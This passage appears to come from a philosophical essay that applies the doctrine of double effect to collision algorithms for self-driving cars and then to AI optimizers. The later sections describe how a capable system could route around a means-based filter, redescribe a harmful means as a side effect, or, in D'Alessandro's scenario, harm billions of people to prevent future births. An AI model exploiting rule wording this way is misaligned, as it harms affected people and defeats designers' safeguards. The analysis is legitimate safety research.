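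Only the third collision fails the means condition, and it would almost never happen. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) estimates injuries with a formula that calculates each party's change of speed from the other's share of their combined mass. By that formula, a 1,500 kg car that hits a standing 75 kg man at 50 km/h slows by only 50 × 75/1,575, or about 2.4 km/h, so his death would not save the five.

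Hitting a stationary car of equal weight would slow the self-driving car by 25 km/h. The manoeuvre would work just as well if the stationary car were empty, so any injury to the people inside is a side effect.

### How a collision algorithm chooses

A collision algorithm need not be a separate program that takes over in an emergency. In Geisslinger and colleagues' design, it is part of the planner that steers the car all the time:

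1. The planner generates many candidate paths.
2. It predicts where other road users will go and calculates the probability of hitting each of them on each path.
3. It estimates how badly each collision would hurt the people involved.
4. It multiplies probability by harm to get a risk for each person, and a cost function combines these risks with other costs, such as delay and discomfort.
5. The car starts to follow the path with the lowest cost, and a moment later the planner begins again.

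Suppose the brakes have failed and, contrary to the calculation above, the heavy man's body could stop the car. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the car steers towards the man, it has a 10% chance of missing him and hitting the five.

| Path | Risk to the five | Risk to one person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Onto the pavement, where a woman is standing | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |
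| Into the heavy man | 5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.65 |

The planner steers into the man because that option has the lowest total, 0.65. The total does not reflect that hitting the man serves as a means, whereas the woman would only have been in the way.

The difference would still affect how the car drives. If the car were certain to hit the man, the cost of that path would fall from 0.65 to 0.50. If it were certain to hit the woman, the cost of the pavement path would rise from 0.72 to 0.80. A planner that chose the pavement would therefore steer to avoid the woman, but one that chose the man's path would steer towards him. It might even follow him if he jumped aside, for the same reason that the terror bomber would follow the children when they leave the hospital.

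Programmers could restore the distinction with the rule that ignores every benefit of harming people. To apply it, the planner would simulate each path again without the person that path endangers. The woman's path still costs 0.72, because the five are safe whether or not she is there. Without the man, the car would reach the five, so his path now costs 2.00 + 0.45 = 2.45. That is worse than driving straight on, so the planner will never choose it.

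### Sharing out the risk

Geisslinger and colleagues wanted their planner to distribute risk fairly. It first looks for paths that keep risk below a maximum acceptable level. For example, it will stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them would exceed this limit. It allows a riskier path only if there is no acceptable one, and it then stops considering delay and comfort. The cost of risk for a path *u* is:

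$$C(u) = a\,[A(u) - R(u)] + d\,D(u) + h\,H(u)$$

- A is the average risk to everyone involved.
- R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.
- D is the average difference in risk between any two people, so it penalises unequal paths.
- H depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

The weights *a*, *d* and *h* determine how much each principle counts. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of weights to society, but use equal weights in their tests.

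None of these terms depends on whether a harm is a means. The published planner would still avoid the heavy man, because its formulas don't account for one collision preventing another. It would count the full risk to both the man and the five. But this protection is accidental, and a planner with a more realistic model of crashes might not protect him.

The equality term can also conflict with the minimization requirement. Suppose one path gives the passenger a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.03, while another gives both a risk of 0.03. With equal weights, the first path scores 0.04, which is 0.02 for average risk plus 0.02 for inequality. The second scores 0.03, all from average risk. If the other terms are the same, the planner chooses the second path because its score is lower, even though it endangers the passenger more and helps nobody.

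Geisslinger and colleagues compared their ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the highest risks to other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were much lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk was similar. The accident results were weaker evidence for the ethical planner, because there were few accidents and the ethical and selfish planners did about the same harm to other road users. The researchers did not test the responsibility term because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

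Later work has kept the general approach. *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) changes how the planner predicts other people's movements. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) compares a selfish cost function with an ethical one that includes an equality principle.

### Why not just brake?

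Some engineers and philosophers think these dilemmas distract from a simple answer. Davnall argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (2019) that if no other vehicle is involved and both paths end in a collision, the car should always brake as hard as it can in a straight line.

The main reason is that braking and steering share a tyre's limited grip. If together they exceed that limit, the tyres start to slide and grip even less. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road and can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second. If it starts braking 10 metres from a pedestrian, it hits her at about 21 km/h. If it instead uses 60% of its grip to swerve, it has up to 80% left for braking, because steering and braking forces act at right angles. After 10 metres it has moved about 2 metres sideways, which may be enough to miss her, but it hits anyone standing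 there at about 29 km/h.

Davnall cites a study which found that a pedestrian's risk of death at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and over five times the risk at 30 km/h. A swerving car may also spin and hit something side-on. According to other figures Davnall quotes, a driver's risk of death in a 30 mph impact is 3% from the front but 25% from the side.

These figures don't settle every case. Hitting one person at 29 km/h might do less harm than hitting five at 21 km/h. Davnall therefore also relies on the limits of what the car can detect and predict. Its sensors may miss a child standing behind an adult, and people may jump into the path of a swerving car. They can more easily predict the path of a car that brakes in a straight line.

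This is a good argument about the second collision, because under the minimization requirement the car must choose the least harmful option, which will usually be to brake. The argument is weaker when other vehicles are involved. If a lorry is heading at the car, stopping may not help much. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a lorry follows closely behind, braking hard may be worse than hitting the tarpaulin. Davnall accepts that such cases have no easy answer, though a general policy of emergency braking may still be good enough.

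Even if cars always braked in emergencies, their designers would still have to decide how much risk to impose in ordinary driving. A car that overtakes a cyclist closely saves its passenger time but endangers the cyclist. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, add that the same manoeuvre can carry different risks for different people. Another driver may not see a car in her blind spot, and a cyclist will suffer more than a motorist if they collide. They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues' planner for estimating risk only from the car's perspective.

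Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with planners that used the car's own perspective, the perspectives of other road users, or both. At one junction, the car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived when its planner used only the car's perspective, but waited under the other planners. Compared with the planner that used only the car's perspective, the one that used both reduced the estimated risk to each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and increased the car's own by 7% to 9%. However, the simulated vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other drivers were about what the car would do.

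Risks of this kind are side effects, so the means condition doesn't apply to them. Walzer's version of the minimization requirement does, and a car follows it when it waits a few seconds at a junction, or accepts slightly more risk to itself, to protect others.

### People who were not in danger

The doctrine can permit a car to swerve into someone on the pavement who was safe until then. Several writers think this person has a stronger claim to protection than the doctrine recognises.

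Santoni de Sio starts from the legal defence of necessity, which can excuse or justify an otherwise criminal act in an emergency. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a companion. In 2001, another English court allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins because both would otherwise have died, although the operation was certain to kill one of them. One judge reasoned much like a defender of double effect, saying that that twin's death would not be the purpose of the surgery.

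Santoni de Sio thinks the second case allows only a narrow exception. The weaker twin was preventing her sister's survival, she would soon have died anyway, and a court had approved the operation. He imagines a similar crash in which six vehicles are about to fall off a bridge. A self-driving car can save the other five by knocking one out-of-control vehicle, which has a toddler inside, over the edge. The programmer could appeal to double effect, since the plan would work just as well if that vehicle were empty. Santoni de Sio thinks this might clear her of intentional murder but not of manslaughter.

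Such a case is extremely unlikely, and Santoni de Sio concludes that cars should not systematically hit people who would otherwise be uninvolved. In his view, they should hit another vehicle rather than a pedestrian or cyclist, even if the pedestrian was careless. Geisslinger and colleagues' responsibility term, by contrast, gives less weight to a careless pedestrian's risk. Santoni de Sio would also forbid a car to choose the safer of two vehicles to hit, although this might reduce injuries. Choosing this way would penalise people for travelling in safe cars and could discourage others from buying them.

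Coca-Vila (2017), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, takes a stricter view based on criminal law. He holds that people must normally bear the dangers that threaten them and may not pass them on to someone who is not responsible. He also refuses to add lives together, because one person's right to life does not become weaker as the number of people on the other side grows. His answers often differ from those the doctrine would suggest:

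| Case | Double effect | Coca-Vila |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail, and the car can save its passenger only by killing a pedestrian on the pavement | Side effect, but one life for one is hard to justify | Do not mount the pavement |
| About ten people run recklessly into the road, and the car can avoid them only by hitting a cyclist | Side effect that saving ten might justify | Hit the group |
| The car can save its passenger only by entering an emergency lane where two children are playing | Side effect, but two deaths to save one person | Enter the lane |
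| Braking kills a motorcyclist who is following too closely, and not braking kills a careless pedestrian | Side effect either way, with equal harm | Draw lots |

The third answer is hard to accept. Coca-Vila argues that the children were already in danger, because everyone can expect a car without brakes to use that lane. But on that view, whether someone is already in danger depends on the layout of the road as well as on where the car is heading, and two playing children can hardly have accepted the risk.

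Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, look for a compromise. They discuss an argument by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller that self-interested people should want all cars to minimise total harm. If people could choose their own car's setting, most would choose to protect themselves, which would make everyone less safe. Since nobody knows where they will be in a future crash, a rule that minimises harm gives each person the best chance of survival.

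Hübner and White object that the same reasoning would support a lottery in which doctors kill a healthy person and use her organs to save several patients. They would still minimise harm, but would distinguish people already involved in a crash from those who are not. The doctrine of double effect can also condemn the lottery, because it uses the victim as a means. But a car that hits a person on the pavement does not use her as a means, so protecting her requires Hübner and White's distinction.

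In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes describes a similar rule from his work with Ford, based on the duty of care that drivers owe to everyone on the road. If a cyclist suddenly enters the car's lane, the car should do everything it can to avoid him. It may cross a double yellow line if the other lane is empty, but it may not swerve into a driver who is obeying the law. Gerdes said that Ford was using the work to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

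### The German rules

In 2017 a German government ethics commission published rules for automated driving. They put human life before property and animals, and prohibit cars from choosing victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. They forbid "offsetting" victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the rules, people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

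The commission's members disagreed about how to explain these rules. The commission cited a German constitutional judgment on hijacked aircraft, which held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. The judgment's idea of using people as a means is broader than the doctrine's. Under the doctrine, the passengers' deaths would be a side effect, because shooting down the plane would protect people on the ground equally well if it were empty of passengers. The commission also noted that programmers do not yet know who the victims will be. Some members thought a car might be allowed to reduce the number of deaths among people who were all already in danger.

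Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted only part of this. The car must have a system that avoids and reduces harm, gives human life the highest priority, and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree added that the car must not put its occupants' lives ahead of other people's. This was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said the company's cars would protect their occupants first.

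These provisions bar a car on a cliff road from treating its passenger's life as more important than the lives on the bus, but they do not clearly require it to drive over the edge. They also do not specify whether a car may swerve away from five people towards one. The commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people would have protected someone standing on the pavement, but the legislature left it out.

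## Does deciding in advance turn a foreseen victim into a target?

A driver who swerves around an obstacle and kills a motorcyclist has usually had no time to think, but a programmer who writes a rule for the same situation has months. Because her rule may specify what kind of vehicle the car should hit, she can seem to be choosing a target rather than accepting a side effect of avoiding the obstacle. If she is, the doctrine would prohibit many rules that seem to cause harm only as a side effect.

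### Lin's two motorcyclists

Cars face such choices more often than other vehicles because a car can often predict several possible crashes and take the path with the least damage. Trains cannot steer, and any collision between aircraft is catastrophic, as Goodall (2014) points out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*.

In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) uses an example he credits to Goodall. A car is about to crash and can swerve into either of two motorcyclists in the lanes beside it, only one of whom wears a helmet. The rider without a helmet would probably die, so a car that minimises harm would hit the helmeted rider. That penalises him for being careful, and other riders might stop wearing helmets so that cars are less likely to hit them.

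The same problem arises with other vehicles. A car programmed to protect its own passengers would hit a light vehicle rather than a heavy one, while a car programmed to protect everyone else would hit a heavy vehicle or a model known to be safe, such as a Volvo. Lin thinks either policy "very much resembles a targeting algorithm", because it systematically singles out vehicles whose owners did nothing wrong. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* reports that in 2014 he had compared such software to that of "military weapons systems".

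Some engineers also speak of targets. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) describes algorithms for "collision target selection" and applies the term even to a rule that the car should never change course.

Lin adds that a programmer cannot use panic as an excuse. He imagines a car waiting at a junction while children cross in front of it. A truck is about to hit the car from behind, which would give the passenger whiplash at worst. The car turns right to avoid the truck, which then hits the children. A human driver might make the same turn without thinking. But if a programmer knowingly wrote a rule that led to this result, Lin thinks a court could see it as premeditated homicide. If she never noticed the possibility, it could be gross negligence.

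These alternatives leave out a programmer who saw that her rule might kill people and accepted the risk to prevent something worse. The doctrine of double effect was made for cases like hers. Under the doctrine, the rule is still wrong at the junction, because avoiding whiplash cannot justify the children's deaths. But those deaths are a side effect and the children are not targets, since turning right would protect the passenger equally well if nobody were crossing.

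### Four complaints in one word

Calling someone a target can mean that the decision to hit him was premeditated, that somebody selected him, that the plan needs him to be hit, or that the rule discriminates against people like him. A decision can deserve any of these complaints without deserving the others:

| Decision | Premeditated? | Selects a victim? | Uses the victim? | Burdens one group? |
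|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bystander impulsively pushes a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A car chooses at random between two motorcyclists | Yes | Only by chance | No | No |
| A car swerves towards the rider with a helmet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A car keeps closer to small cars than to trucks | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A car rams a skidding motorcyclist to deflect him from a crowd | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

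The fourth case is from Goodall's *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016). A 2014 Google patent describes a car that moves slightly off-centre in its lane, away from a truck on one side and towards a small car on the other. This lowers the total risk but shifts more of it onto the small car. Goodall thinks this would hardly matter if one driver did it, but could have substantial consequences if every driverless car did.

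The last case comes from Keeling's *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2019). Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car simply to brake, even though the motorcyclist will then kill the pedestrians. He explains this by the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The means condition suggests another explanation, because the car would save the pedestrians by hitting the motorcyclist.

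Premeditation does not turn a side effect into a means. The tactical bomber may plan his raid for weeks and still foresee the neighbours' deaths without intending them. But someone who plans ahead has time to look for less harmful options, so she must do more to meet the minimization requirement. Goodall imagines a trial in 2034, after a drunken man has fallen in front of a driverless car. The family's lawyer asks the designer why the car did not swerve into an empty vehicle in the next lane. Courts rarely ask a human driver that question, since he can say he acted on instinct.

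As this trial suggests, a rule to stay in lane also needs a defence. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that self-driving cars should not swerve in such dilemmas, even if we should divert the trolley in an apparently similar case. His policy is as premeditated as those in Lin's examples, but it selects victims by where they are rather than by what they wear or drive.

A company also cannot avoid the problem by writing no rule. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* notes that a car built only to avoid crashes cannot choose between different kinds of harm when every path is likely to injure someone. The car will still hit somebody in that situation, and its makers know this beforehand.

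Selecting a victim does not make the harm a means either. The World Economic Forum's *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* gives Lin's example of a couch falling off a truck on a Los Angeles freeway. The car behind the couch cannot brake because a lorry is following it too closely. An SUV on the left could probably withstand a collision, but a saloon car on the right might not.

Suppose a programmer decided a year ago that the car should take the path with the fewest expected deaths. The car estimates 0.9 deaths if it brakes, 0.4 if it goes right and 0.1 if it goes left, so it goes left and hits the sport-utility vehicle in that lane. If the lane had been empty, the estimate for going left would have been zero, and the car would have had even more reason to go that way. The other vehicle's strength is a reason to prefer the left lane, but hitting it does not help the car escape.

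One can test other rules the same way, by adding an empty lane. A car that minimises harm will take it. If a car would pass up the empty lane in order to hit a motorcyclist, its rule requires it to hit someone.

Lin sometimes mentions targeting people together with putting them at greater risk, though the doctrine treats these as very different acts. Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You* quotes him on cars that deliberately "target [pedestrians] or put them at greater risk".

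The complaint about discrimination still stands, because the helmet rule may be unfair even though the rider's injury is a side effect. The doctrine's traditional conditions do not mention fairness, although Moschella's version of the proportionality condition includes it. The rule could also fail an ordinary test of proportionality once riders respond to it, which studying a single crash would not reveal. If the rule saved two riders a year but led so many others to give up their helmets that five more died, it would do more harm than good.

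### Rules that need a victim

Suppose a company lacks data on collisions with bicycles, so it programs its cars to hit a cyclist, if one is within reach, when a crash is unavoidable. The company is targeting cyclists because it needs the impact to produce the data. A human driver who decided to hit a cyclist for the same reason half a second before a crash would be targeting the cyclist too.

Other rules are harder to classify because the same manoeuvre can serve different purposes. Some people think the car should hit the motorcyclist without a helmet because he was reckless. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both argued in 2020 that people who cause a dangerous situation may have to bear more of the risk. This argument fits a rider who caused the crash better than one who was only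 riding without a helmet. But even if it covers both, it only weakens the rider's complaint about being hit, and nobody's purpose requires hitting him.

A government might instead want cars to hit riders without helmets so that others would start wearing them. The injuries would then serve the government's aim by frightening people, as the deaths serve the terror bomber's. Nyholm also describes John Harris's 2020 objection that self-driving cars must not "punish" people by condemning them to death. This is a good objection to the deterrent rule, but not to minimising harm, because a car that does so is not punishing anyone.

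Harris was responding to the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked the public whom a self-driving car should kill in cartoon-like dilemmas. He thinks society should settle such questions through slow legal and moral deliberation instead of gut reactions. Slow deliberation is a way of deciding in advance, so he cannot object to premeditation as such.

A rule that serves the company can also be indefensible without targeting anyone. Goodall imagines software that sets how much room cars give pedestrians based on past legal settlements in each district. Injured people in poor districts may have settled for less, so the cars pass closer to pedestrians there. The company still pays something for every collision and would prefer none, so any extra injuries are side effects, but saving money on compensation does not justify them. In Goodall's version, the programmers mean well and do not notice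 the problem. If they noticed and kept the rule to save money, they would resemble Foot's merchants, who knowingly sold poisonous oil for profit.

### Planning for accidents

If planning differs from reacting in ways that matter morally, the trolley problem may be a poor guide for programmers. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, list several differences, which bear on the charge of targeting in different ways:

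| | Trolley problem | Planning for accidents | Relevance to targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One person | Engineers, lawyers, citizens and others | Makes it harder to say whose intention counts |
| When | On the spot | Long before any crash | Removes the excuse of panic |
| What they consider | A few stated facts | Anything relevant | Lets them count effects such as riders giving up helmets |
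| Responsibility | Set aside | Moral and legal | Allows for riders who caused the crash |
| What they know | Certain outcomes | Risks and estimates | Gives them a rate of deaths but no particular victim |

None of these differences makes a victim part of the plan. Nyholm and Smids suggest that minimising the expected number of deaths can seem easier to justify as a policy for future accidents than as a standard for judging how a driver reacted. If they are right, deciding calmly in advance makes the policy more acceptable, contrary to what Lin's argument implies.

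Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. In one of their examples, a truck veers towards a self-driving car with five passengers, and the car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Many people might reject this manoeuvre if it were certain to kill him but accept it if the chance of killing him were 1%.

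Keeling disagrees, because nobody can weigh a risk without first deciding how bad the outcome would be, and trolley cases can help us decide. For example, a programmer might give a death a value of −1 if it is a side effect and −3 if it is a means. A 10% chance of death would then count as −0.1 in the first case and −0.3 in the second.

This method suits the weaker version of the doctrine but not an absolute ban, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, and an infinite penalty would rule out any action with even a one-in-a-billion chance of using someone as a means.

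### Before anyone knows the victim

In 1996 Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance, a case that Nyholm recounts. Its programmers must decide whether it should always get dying patients to hospital as fast as possible, even if it runs over pedestrians on the way. These deaths would be side effects, because the ambulance would be at least as fast if the road were empty. The pedestrians may also have benefited from the rule, since anyone who walks through the town could one day be the patient.

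Suppose the town has 100,000 residents, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying because an ambulance comes too late or hits them, so about ten die each year. The new rule reduces the total to six, including the pedestrians who are hit. If all residents are equally likely to need the ambulance, and equally likely to be in its way, the rule lowers each person's risk by 40%. This doesn't compensate a pedestrian who is killed, but when the programmers wrote the rule, he had as much reason to want it as anyone else. The terror bomber's victims never had such a reason to want his raid.

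This justification fails for people who are always exposed. Suppose 1,000 of the residents are street cleaners who work on the road all day, and the rule raises their risk to 5 in 10,000. The total could still be six deaths, but the cleaners would be five times as likely to die as before. Pedestrians in Goodall's poor districts may be in the same position if they walk everywhere and can rarely afford to ride in the cars. The programmers know which group the rule makes worse off, even though they don't know who will die, so they owe that group a different justification.

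A shared benefit also cannot excuse using people as a means. If it could, it would justify Hübner and White's organ lottery, since everyone who entered might one day need a transplant.

### If the car cannot stop

A collision rule takes effect only under certain conditions, such as when the car cannot stop. Someone who packs an umbrella intends to open it if it rains, and she has this intention even on a dry day. A critic could similarly say that the programmer already intends the car to hit a motorcyclist if the rule's conditions are met.

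This description fits a weapon with a pre-authorised target list. Suppose a commander approves attacks on a certain type of tank and launches a drone to destroy any that it finds. He does not know which tanks, if any, it will find, but he intends to destroy whatever matches the list. If a tank drives away, the drone should follow it, and if no tank appears, the mission has failed. But if a motorcyclist brakes in time to avoid Lin's car, the programmer has still achieved her aim.

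The programmer may hope that the car will never need her rule, but that doesn't show that she has no intention to kill. A government that threatens to destroy an enemy's cities if it is attacked may sincerely hope never to do so, yet it still has a conditional intention to kill civilians, because killing them is the retaliation it plans. The programmer's case differs because her plan for a crash is to get the car out of its lane, and killing someone is not part of that plan.

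The programmer's rule is more like another part of the drone's orders, the limit on civilian deaths. Commanders also set this limit in advance, and it applies to people they cannot name. A commander who accepts up to two civilian deaths for each tank does not want the drone to look for two civilians to kill. He still has to justify the deaths he accepts, and so does the programmer, whose rule may run in millions of cars.

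The company that wants data on bicycle crashes comes much closer to choosing targets in advance. From the day it releases its software, it intends its cars to hit cyclists whenever the opportunity arises, even if no car ever hits one.

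## Could a capable optimizer abuse the permission for side effects?

The company that wants data on bicycle crashes violates the means condition because its plan needs cars to hit cyclists. If it found a different plan that injured the same cyclists only as a by-product, the means condition would no longer protect them, and their safety would depend on proportionality and minimization.

An optimizer is a system that searches for the plan that scores highest on some goal. A person usually considers a few plans and feels uneasy about any that would hurt someone. An optimizer may compare thousands, and if its score leaves out the harm, nothing steers it away from a harmful plan that the doctrine happens to permit, even if it isn't hostile or deceptive.

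### Rerouting the plan

When programmers forbid a plan, an optimizer may switch to the most similar plan they did not forbid. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an older wiki article on AI alignment, describes this as a foreseeable problem with penalizing particular bad behaviours.

The means condition can have the same effect. In an invented example, a government asks a system to plan a mine that will supply metal for hospital equipment. The system rejects plans that use harm as a means and plans whose benefit is less than twice the harm, counting each illness as one point.

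| Plan | Benefit | Illnesses | Role of the illnesses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminate the village well so that people leave, then mine under their houses | 100 | 20 | Means | Forbidden |
| Mine the next hill and let waste seep into the well | 98 | 20 | Side effect | Permitted |
| Mine the next hill and seal in the waste | 90 | 0 | None | Permitted |

The system chooses to let the waste seep out because that is the permitted plan with the highest benefit. The means condition has left the government two points worse off without helping the villagers.

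The rule that ignores every benefit of harming people would block a version of this plan that secretly relied on harming the villagers. Suppose 30 of the plan's 98 points came from a shorter road that the government could build once sick villagers had moved away. Without those points the plan would score 68, and the system would seal in the waste instead. But if the hill would yield 98 points even with the village empty, the plan would keep its full score and the system would still choose it.

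A system that considers more plans is more likely to find one that is very productive and harmful only as a side effect. If each plan has an independent 1% chance of fitting that description, someone who considers ten plans has about a 10% chance of finding one, while a system that considers 1,000 will almost certainly find one. The system will also find more harmless plans, but it will choose whichever plan scores highest.

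### Describing the means narrowly

The system could also keep the plan to contaminate the well and describe it differently. The plan requires the water to be undrinkable so that the villagers leave, but it doesn't require anybody to drink it. Under this description the illnesses are a side effect, so the closeness problem arises again.

People can reject an absurd description when they hear it. A program applies the means condition to whatever variables its causal model contains, and if the system learned that model from data, perhaps nobody has examined them. The plan to poison the well passes the means condition if the model has separate variables for "well unusable" and "villagers ill", but fails if the model has a single variable, "well poisoned", that a programmer has marked as a harm.

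Quinn's version of the doctrine is harder to evade in this way. The system deliberately deprives the villagers of water for its own purposes, and this makes them ill, so its action counts as direct agency. Fischer and colleagues objected that Quinn's definition covers too much, but that may be a smaller problem when the doctrine is used to filter a machine's plans, because the machine can refer doubtful ones to a person.

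### A goal worth almost any harm

Many philosophers who reject an absolute ban on harming people accept a harm-benefit asymmetry. On this view, reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than reasons for providing a benefit of similar size. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* explains that this asymmetry makes it wrong to kill one person to save three, but permissible to kill one to save billions.

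In another invented example, a medical research system's plan would use a region's whole electricity supply for a month. Hospitals would lose power and 5,000 people would die. Their deaths would contribute nothing to the research, so they are side effects. The programmers permit such a plan only if it can be expected to save at least 100 lives for each death.

| Lives saved if the research succeeds | Chance of success | Expected lives saved | Lives saved per death | Verdict |
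|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 20 | Forbidden |
| 10 million | 10% | 1 million | 200 | Permitted |
| 1 trillion | 1 in a million | 1 million | 200 | Permitted |

The last row might describe a system that counts everyone who could live in the distant future. A one-in-a-million chance of helping them is enough to justify the 5,000 deaths. If the benefit were ten times larger again, the ratio would be 2,000 to one, and the weaker version of the doctrine might permit killing people as a means. The absolute version would still forbid such killing, but it sets no upper limit on side effects.

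A defender can reply that the proportionality condition concerns moral value, not a system's score. A trillion points for winning at chess would not justify cutting off a hospital's power. Some theories of proportionality also exclude certain benefits. These replies help, but somebody still has to estimate the benefits that count, and a system that picks the plan with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose benefits it has overestimated.

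### Small harms that add up

Suppose a system manages water for 10,000 farms and decides separately whether to dig a well for each. One well lowers the groundwater by a millimetre, which harms nobody, so the system approves every well. Together they lower it by ten metres, and the wells in nearby villages run dry.

The limit of two civilian deaths per tank raised a similar problem, but each strike did visible harm, whereas a check on a single well finds no harm to weigh. The obvious remedy is to assess the whole policy, but someone must decide what the policy includes. If 50 companies each run a system that digs 200 wells, each system will find that its own wells lower the water by only 20 centimetres.

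### Why capability matters

A household robot with a badly chosen goal can do only limited damage, such as breaking a vase. As systems become more capable, more of their effects fall on people who have nothing to do with their goals. Most of the resulting harm would be incidental. While pursuing its goal, a system would use land, water or electricity that people need, or disrupt services they depend on.

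Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the coffee-fetching robot intends to stay switched on but does not intend any shortage its electricity use causes. A ban on intended harm would not cover such a shortage, just as it would not cover the expense and disruption the agents caused Hugging Face.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that powerful AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that they have not substantiated their claim that extremely powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with humanity. They have since defended the claim in a reply. The worry about side effects requires only that a system be powerful and give too little weight to what it disturbs. A system that cared enough about people would have little need for the doctrine's permission to cause harmful side effects.

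### D'Alessandro on moral rules and safety

D’Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI system could follow respectable moral rules and still endanger humanity. He is writing about deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties and prohibitions instead of on producing the best outcome. His targets are broader than the doctrine of double effect, but one of his arguments applies directly to the proportionality condition:

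1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. By the harm-benefit asymmetry, a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of life to the child are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Therefore, having children is wrong.

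Parents don't intend their children's pain or use it as a means, so whether the doctrine permits having children depends on proportionality. To stop the research system from cutting off the hospitals, programmers might require benefits to outweigh harms by 100 to one. But under the same ratio, having a child would be permissible only if the child's life contained a hundred times as much good as bad. D'Alessandro considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, which might permit having children. He objects that the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, on which only outcomes matter.

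A system that accepted this argument might simply refuse to help people have children, since deontological rules usually govern an agent's own actions. D'Alessandro worries that the system may expect people to use it, or a later version of it, to create enormous numbers of new beings, for example by settling other galaxies. If it acted to minimize its own future wrongs, it might kill or disable about 10<sup>10</sup> people to avoid helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> new beings.

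The means condition is useful against this plan because the system would harm people to stop them from using it. The absolute version of the condition forbids the plan if the harm is grave enough. The weaker version might allow it, since the plan would prevent the creation of ten trillion people for each person it harmed.

D'Alessandro also imagines gentler methods. The system might persuade a small group of leaders, or buy up a large share of the resources civilization needs and keep their prices high so that people could not afford children. In the second plan, the hardship is still a means. But if the system wanted the resources for something else, the same hardship would be a side effect.

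An anonymous referee asked whether a system with such strict principles would shut itself down. D'Alessandro answers that its designers might have prevented this after earlier systems shut themselves down. A related argument from Mogensen and MacAskill concludes that we should do as little as possible, because almost everything we do affects who will be born and therefore what harms occur. D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's reply that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act doesn't increase anyone's prior risk of harm.

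A similar restriction might ease the programmers' dilemma. They could require a high ratio for plans that increase someone's risk, such as cutting off a hospital's power, and a lower one for acts that only affect who will exist. They would then need to decide whether having a child increases the child's risk, which is hard because the child would not otherwise exist.

In an online discussion of a draft, D'Alessandro agreed that powerful AI might exploit the wording of moral rules in unpredictable ways. He also compared a proposal for rules based on people's boundaries to libertarian deontology, which protects people from interference and from use without their consent. He notes in his paper that libertarian theories have trouble with someone who buys all of a scarce resource others need. This is a serious weakness here because taking resources is one of the main ways a powerful system could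 cause harm without aiming at it.

Recent experiments give some reason to train models on deontological principles anyway. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on answers revised to fit one of four sets of principles. The deontological set prohibited treating people merely as instruments. Some versions of the model were trained on safety examples from only one category, either harassment or illegal acts. These versions still did better than the original model on a broad safety test, whichever set of principles was used.

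This test mainly covers requests for help with harmful acts, such as making weapons or committing cybercrime. It does not test D'Alessandro's worry that a powerful system could apply its principles correctly and reach a dangerous conclusion. Del Pinal and colleagues also found that the ranking of the four sets of principles changed when the training examples were narrower. Good results in familiar cases may therefore be a poor guide to how a set of principles will work in unfamiliar ones.

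### Comparing plans and capping harm

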